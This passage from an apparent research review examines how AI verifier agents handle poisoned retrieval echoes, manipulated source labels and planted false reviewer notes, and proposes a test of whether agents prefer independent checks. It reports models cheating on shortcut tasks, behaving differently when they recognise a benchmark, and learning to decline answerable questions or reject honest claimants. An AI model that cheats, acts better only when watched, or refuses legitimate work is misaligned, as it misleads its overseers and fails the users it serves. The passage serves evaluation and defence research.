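Under a common training algorithm, the size of this penalty sometimes has no effect. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a question, declines three times and answers wrongly three times. The rewards are 0 and −0.1, with an average of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of +1 and −1. A penalty of 10 would give the same scores. Training this way taught the agent to decline 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. EchoSpec therefore subtracts the average without dividing.

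The table compares three versions of the same 7B model.

| | Untrained | Exact-match reward | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers changed by eight false echoes | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Original passage found despite eight echoes | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Correct answers with eight false echoes | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Declined to answer when the evidence was missing | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |

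EchoSpec halved the damage from false echoes, and the result held with two search methods that the agent had not used in training. But the agent still answered only one question in six correctly when eight echoes were present. It declined to answer 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was available, so its refusals are only a weak sign that it recognises missing evidence.

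The evidence bonus contributed little, since removing it left the share of changed answers at about 29%. It seemed to help only when the smaller model had to produce its own examples for the imitation stage, where it lowered the share from 56.0% to 51.5%. The imitation stage mattered much more. A version trained with the main reward but without that stage or the bonus changed 69.4% of its correct answers. Untrained models rarely search past the echoes, so reinforcement learning has few successful attempts to build on.

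Some of the trained agent's resistance to echoes may come from recognising their style. The agent changed 19% of its correct answers when the model that wrote the training examples also wrote the echoes, and 39% when an unfamiliar model wrote them. If the agent were recognising the copying rather than the style, the two rates should be about equal. True and false echoes had the same wording apart from the answer, so style could not reveal which were true, but the agent could still have learned to distrust anything that resembled an echo.

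TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of similar passages, reduced changed answers to 22.8% without training, compared with 28.9% for EchoSpec. But the filtered model answered only 9.4% of questions correctly, because removing echoes doesn't find the missing passage. Combining the filter with EchoSpec reduced changed answers to 12.8% and raised correct answers to 19.0%.

EchoSpec also teaches agents to trust the original passage even after someone has altered it. In some training cases, the researchers edited that passage to contain the false answer and rewarded the agent for repeating it, so that it would follow updated evidence instead of its memory. But a refund agent with the same training might believe a carrier's record that the buyer had edited. It would have learned to prefer an original source to copies, which is useful, but not to check who can change the original.

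### Source labels as a shortcut

Training can also teach an agent to rely on a source's label instead of its content. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim with several pieces of evidence, each labelled as coming from a high-trust, medium-trust, low-trust or unknown source. The models gave a verdict and a confidence level, and indicated whether to search for more evidence. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence.

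When the labels became less favourable, confidence nearly always fell and requests for more evidence nearly always rose, which is sensible. But some verdicts changed too. Among cases where the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap, an 8B model changed 10.5% of its verdicts without reinforcement learning and 15.0% with it, although the reward did not depend on the labels. Training made little consistent difference for a 4B model.

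In the training data, every claim with a low-trust source was false, and every true claim had only high-trust sources. A model could therefore earn rewards through a shortcut, by treating a low-trust label as a sign of falsehood. Su and colleagues list this as a limitation but did not train a model on balanced data to see whether the effect disappeared.

Two results suggest that the data may not be the whole explanation. The untrained models already used the labels this way to some extent. Also, a model that had learned "low trust means false" should switch more often between "supported" and "refuted", but those switches fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The overall increase in switching came entirely from switches to or from "not enough information", which rose from 6.3% to 12.5%.

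Such a switch may be justified if the verifier is suspending judgement, since evidence from an unreliable source is weaker. But Su and colleagues want the verdict to depend only on the text, because labels can be outdated and an attacker might change them. A switch from "supported" to "refuted" is harder to defend, since a less reliable report in favour of a claim doesn't become evidence against it.

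Instructions not to let the labels decide the verdict increased the share of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, mainly because they also advised the models to search further when only low-trust sources were available. Training on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped labels but the same correct verdict, reduced changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% in the 4B model and had no detectable effect in the 8B model.

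The same shortcut could arise in a refund simulator where the carrier's record is always right and suspicious photos are always fake. An agent could earn full rewards by always trusting the carrier's database. To make the agent consider who controls a source, the training cases would need to include corrupted carrier records, odd-looking photos from honest buyers, and reliable evidence from unfamiliar sources. Swapping tool names between cases would also make it harder for the agent to learn to favor a particular name.

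### What developers aim for

These experiments train specific skills with numerical rewards. Some developers also describe in writing how they want their models to reason. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written for its Claude models, mostly explains considerations to weigh instead of giving fixed rules. Anthropic hopes that Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the document in training to criticise and revise its own responses.

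To check evidence, this approach relies on the model to judge when a source is good enough, which could work better than a fixed rule such as "always query the carrier". But a critic reviewing a written answer can correct only the problems it can notice. If the answer cites three sources that share an origin and nothing in the conversation shows this, a critic that reads only the conversation will probably miss it too.

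A statement of aims is also not evidence that training achieved them. The Claude models' misjudgements during the 2026 security exercises are some evidence of how the models behave, but they don't directly test the constitution. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, generally available models, so it may not have applied to the internal research model involved in one of the incidents.

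## Measuring whether an agent prefers independent checks

To test whether training has produced the preference, an experimenter needs a definition that an agent can fail to meet. An agent *prefers independent checks* if, without being told to, it chooses the more independent of the available channels when the information is worth the resources needed to get it, and lets the result change its verdict.

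An agent fails this test if it queries a record as often when the claimant can edit it as when the claimant can't. It also fails if it spends more on a check than a better verdict is worth, or if it looks up the record and then gives the verdict it would have given without looking.

The condition about instructions excludes agents whose developers chose the checks, because an agent can show a preference only if it decides for itself what to check. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of verifier agents, defines an agentic judge as one that bases its verdict on explicit checks and their results. Some of these judges follow a fixed sequence of checks, while others decide as they go what to inspect and when to stop.

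When the fakes are crude, accuracy can't show whether an agent prefers independent checks. The number of tool calls can't show it either, because an agent can investigate thoroughly and then ignore what it found. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave four models tools for inspecting other agents' finished work, then added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40% of a model's previously correct verdicts, depending on the model and the tasks. In one case, the model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and still judged the run a failure. Even a note whose author admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

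In 67% to 75% of these reversals by two Claude models, the model had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The Claude models also reversed more correct verdicts in runs where they took more turns, while two open-weight models reversed fewer in such runs. Hard cases may take longer and be easier to overturn, so this doesn't show that investigating does harm. But counting tool calls would have made the Claude models look most careful in the runs where the note misled them most often.

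### Suspicion of honest sources

General suspicion can also look like a preference for checking. An agent that rejects most claims accepts few false ones, whatever it checks, so the problem shows up only when the test includes honest claimants. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested for this with older open-weight models and a small version of the corrupted reward channel.

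In the game, one of two options pays a point and the other pays nothing, and a reporter states the result of each round. The reports are accurate for four rounds. After that, the options may swap values, the reporter may start stating the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen. If the reports reverse, a swap and a lying reporter explain them equally well, and further rounds cannot distinguish between the two. Nik Khah therefore added a verified record of what one later round paid, alongside the reporter's claim about it. Under the rules, a reporter that starts lying never stops, so this one comparison shows whether it is honest.

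| | Recognised a lying reporter | Called an honest reporter a liar when nothing had changed | Called an honest reporter a liar when the values had swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 26% | 48% |

The 38% is the best supported of the four high rates for the two larger models. Qwen 72B made no mistakes in those cases when the prompt stated what had happened, so it could understand the question. The other three rates should be discounted if the rules Nik Khah set before the runs are applied to each situation separately. Both models got the swapped-value cases wrong too often even when the prompt stated the answer, and Llama became less accurate when Nik Khah added the record to a prompt that already stated that nothing had changed.

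Details with no bearing on honesty greatly affected how accurately the models judged honest reporters. The Qwen models were 24 to 35 percentage points less accurate when the record covered the sixth round instead of the fifth, and Llama's accuracy changed by 21 to 32 points depending on which letter stood for "honest". Neither detail changed accuracy on lying reporters by more than 4 points.

With a 38% error rate on honest reporters and one corrupt source in ten, 342 of every 442 accusations would be wrong.

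The models also failed to use their correct verdicts about the reporter. Later in the game, the reporter states what each of two new options paid. When the Qwen models had correctly answered that the reporter always states the opposite of the truth, a separate prompt asked them which new option paid. They still chose the one the reporter favoured more than 80% of the time.

The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, and might do better if they could reason first. The record was also in the prompt already, so the study tests how models use a check, not whether they would choose one. But Brown and colleagues found a similar tendency to reject in models that could reason and investigate. On four of their five task sets, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did.

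### An experiment with mugs

The following design is an illustration with invented numbers. Buyers collect their parcels from a pickup point, where a clerk opens each parcel and records the condition of its contents. A refund agent receives a claim that a mug arrived broken, together with a photo. It loses 10 points for a wrong verdict in either direction. Before deciding, it can buy another photo from the buyer or the pickup record, both at the same price. The experimenter varies four things:

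- The mug did or did not arrive broken.
- The photo is convincing or odd-looking. Of the claims with convincing photos, 80% are true, compared with 50% of those with odd ones.
- The pickup record is the clerk's own entry, a copy of the buyer's complaint, or an entry that the buyer can edit. The clerk's entry is right 95% of the time. The other two always say that the mug was broken.
- A query costs 1, 3 or 6 points.

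The instructions give these rates and the scoring, but no advice on whether to check. A free page describes who wrote the record and who can change it, without using words such as "independent" or "reliable". A second photo always supports the buyer, so it has no value as evidence.

When the photo is convincing, an agent that accepts the claim unchecked is wrong 20% of the time and loses 2 points on average. When the photo is odd, an unchecked verdict loses 5 points on average. Following the clerk's entry loses 0.5 points on average in either case, so the entry is worth 1.5 points with a convincing photo and 4.5 with an odd one. An agent that prefers independent checks would therefore buy the clerk's entry at 1 point whatever the photo looked like, at 3 points only if the photo was odd, and never at 6. It would never spend points on a copy or an entry that the buyer can edit.

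The experimenter can then measure:

1. How often the agent's first query goes to the clerk's entry, out of all cases in which that entry is worth its price.
2. The price at which the agent stops asking. This should lie between 1 and 3 points for convincing photos and between 3 and 6 for odd ones.
3. How often the verdict changes when the experimenter reruns a case and alters only the clerk's entry. Models sometimes change their verdicts between identical runs, so the experimenter should also rerun some cases unchanged.
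4. The share of false claims that the agent accepts.
5. The share of honest claimants that it rejects.

The table shows how four imaginary agents would score with a 1-point deduction and equal numbers of convincing and odd photos. The last three columns cover the cases with the clerk's own entry.

| Agent | First asks for the clerk's entry | First asks for the record when the buyer can edit it | Verdict changes with the clerk's entry | False claims accepted | Honest claimants rejected |
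|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers independent checks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Always looks up the record | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Looks up the clerk's entry, then judges by the photo | 100% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 38% |
| Rejects if either the clerk's entry or the photo looks wrong | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1% | 42% |

The agent that prefers independent checks can be distinguished from the one that always looks up the record only in cases where the record is editable. The suspicious agent accepts the fewest false claims, so it would come first in any ranking that excluded honest claimants.

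The experimenter should report copied and editable records separately, since training like EchoSpec's may help with the first and not the second.

### How many cases the experiment needs

Suppose an agent sends 60% of its first queries to the clerk's entry before training and 70% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the experimenter needs about

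*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

cases for each version of the agent. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval around the 60% would run from about 46% to 74%.

The clerk's entry is worth its price in three of the six combinations of photo and price, so 118 cases per combination would be enough for this measure. With three kinds of record, the whole design would then need about 2,100 cases for each version. Measuring false acceptances would require more cases, because only a fifth of the claims with convincing photos are false.

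Rewording a case doesn't produce a new independent one. Nik Khah used 64 games in four wordings, or 256 prompts for each situation. Qwen 72B was 62% accurate on honest reporters when nothing had changed. Nik Khah calculated the 95% interval around that figure by resampling whole games, and it extends nearly 10 points either way. It would have extended about 6 points if the prompts had been independent, so the 256 prompts gave only as much precision as about 100 independent ones. At that ratio, an experimenter who used four wordings of each mug case would need about 900 prompts for each version of the agent, not 353.

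### Verdicts when part of the evidence is hidden

An agent must notice that something is missing before it can choose to check. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested this with recordings of agents' work from four benchmarks. They made three shortened versions of each recording. One replaced several tool calls with a single marker, another presented a block of work as if the agent had delegated it, with only the result visible, and the third replaced the earlier history with a marker. Seven models judged both the full and the shortened recordings.

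When the tool calls were hidden, the verifier lost 31% of the verdicts it had gotten right with the full recording. A verdict counts as lost if the verifier gets it wrong, abstains or gives an unusable answer. Hiding delegated work also lost 31%, and hiding the earlier history lost 20%. Restoring the hidden part recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two models, restoring the hidden part recovered 74% to 83%, while asking again with the same shortened recording recovered 23% to 33%.

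One of the four verification procedures let the model request the hidden part of the recording before deciding. The models did so in 37.4% of cases, and more often for tool calls and delegated work than for earlier history. On the two benchmarks with clear good and bad outcomes, the option to ask seems to have made the models more likely to reject both bad and good runs. They accepted 26.2% of the bad runs they had rightly rejected after seeing the full recording, compared with 41.3% for models that had to judge at once. They also rejected 13.1% of the good runs they had rightly accepted after seeing the full recording, compared with 6.6%. The comparison is rough because the rates for each procedure cover only the runs that models using it had judged correctly from the full recording.

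In another procedure, the model audited its first verdict without new evidence. The audit fixed 8.7% of the wrong or missing verdicts but spoiled 28.5% of the correct ones, so thinking more about the same material did not replace asking for new evidence.

It is hard to say whether 37.4% is too low, because the models were instructed to ask only if the hidden part was necessary, and in some recordings it probably made no difference. A better measure would be the request rate in cases where the hidden part decided the matter, as Wang et al. counted the share of probes aimed at decisive evidence. The models also gave up nothing by asking, and the answers came from the same recording. The study therefore measures whether a verifier notices a gap and asks about it, but not whether it prefers an independent source or would give something up to use one.

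### What existing benchmarks measure

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest existing test of judges that can inspect an environment. Its 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs cover three areas: web research, files and databases, and office programs. For web research, the judge can search the web. For the other two areas, software replays the recorded actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge can then examine with tools. An earlier benchmark, DevAI, also allows such inspection but covers only software development. Sheshanarayana and Goli mention another, SkillTV-Bench, which tests how well judges inspect the work of agents with added skills.

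AJ-Bench scores judges by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted runs that really succeeded) with recall (the share of successful runs that the judge accepted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77. This shows that inspection helps, but judges with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. In the mug experiment, the agent that judges by the photo accepts 29% of false claims and would have an F1 of 0.70, while the suspicious agent accepts 1% and would have an F1 of 0.73. If half the runs in a test succeeded, a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 of 0.67.

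The table compares AJ-Bench and the three studies above with the measures from the mug experiment.

| Measure | AJ-Bench | Brown and colleagues | Sheshanarayana and Goli | Nik Khah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query goes to the independent source | No | No | No | No |
| Price at which the agent stops asking | No | No | No | No |
| Verdict changes when only the source's answer changes | No | Partly, using a note that contains no evidence | Partly, by hiding and restoring evidence | Yes |
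| False acceptances and false rejections | Only combined in F1 | Yes | On two of four benchmarks | Yes |

AJ-Bench comes closest to testing prices, because it varies how many turns the judge may take. Raising the limit improved the results, especially when it was low. But a limit forces every judge to stop, so it doesn't show how much a judge values another check, as a price would. The adoption and override rates from the experiments with false tool results overlap with the third measure, but they don't show which source the agent would have chosen.

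### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may check more carefully when it recognises that it is in an experiment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test that offered models a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of runs to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

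OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated. OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and it advised readers to consider such results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

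An agent could easily recognise the mug experiment as a test, because few refund desks score their staff in points or explain who can edit each record. An experimenter could mix the test cases with ordinary claims and express the price as a charge to the shop's budget. They could also tell the agent in some cases that it is being tested. If the agent checks the clerk's entry first more often in those cases, it behaves differently when it expects to be observed. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test without being told.

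### Labels, snapshots and wrong answer keys

An agent may be able to tell from a source's name whether it is reliable. Brown and colleagues varied their false notes and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave most weight to a note from a "domain expert" and least to one from an earlier AI judge. Notes containing "definitely" had more effect than notes containing "might". If the mug experiment called the clerk's entry the "official pickup record", an agent might choose it for its title. The experimenter should therefore use that title equally often for copied and editable records, and vary the order in which the agent sees its options.

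These changes must also be independent of one another. In Nik Khah's original games, the record of the sixth round and the position of the letter meaning "honest" both depended on whether the game's number was odd or even, so they always changed together. Nik Khah could not tell which of the two had misled a model until running a second set with the letters reversed. The mug experiment would have the same problem if the clerk's entry appeared first only when it was cheap.

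Zhang and colleagues built MIRAGE-Bench by freezing an agent's situation just before a likely mistake and asking for its next action. These fixed snapshots make a test easy to repeat and could show which source an agent would query first. But they contain no reply to that query, so they can't show whether the reply would change the verdict.

A simulator can answer only the queries its designer foresaw. For example, when the buyer can edit the pickup record, a good verifier might want to phone the clerk. If the simulator has no telephone, the experimenter can't tell from the log whether the agent wanted to call or never thought of it. The experimenter could add a tool that accepts any request in plain words and records it, even if it usually replies that the information is unavailable.

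Finally, the answer key may be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% of them because their tests could reject valid solutions. A later benchmark used 500 tasks that passed this screening, and a year afterwards 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

Even a few wrong labels can distort the measurement of a low error rate. Suppose an agent accepts 5% of false claims and 95% of true ones, but a tenth of the claims labelled false are actually true. Its measured false-acceptance rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, nearly three times the real rate.

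Before using a benchmark's official verdicts as labels, Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the programs that produced them. For example, they confirmed that a program accepted a known good solution and rejected some bad ones, and they examined any unexpected verdict by hand. In the mug experiment, the designer decides whether each mug arrived broken, so the label is correct. But an image generator may draw an intact mug when asked for a cracked one, so someone still has to check that the photos match the labels.

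With real claims, the experimenter would also need an answer key from outside the sources the agent can query. If the key came from the pickup record, an agent that trusted an altered entry would get full marks for a wrong verdict.
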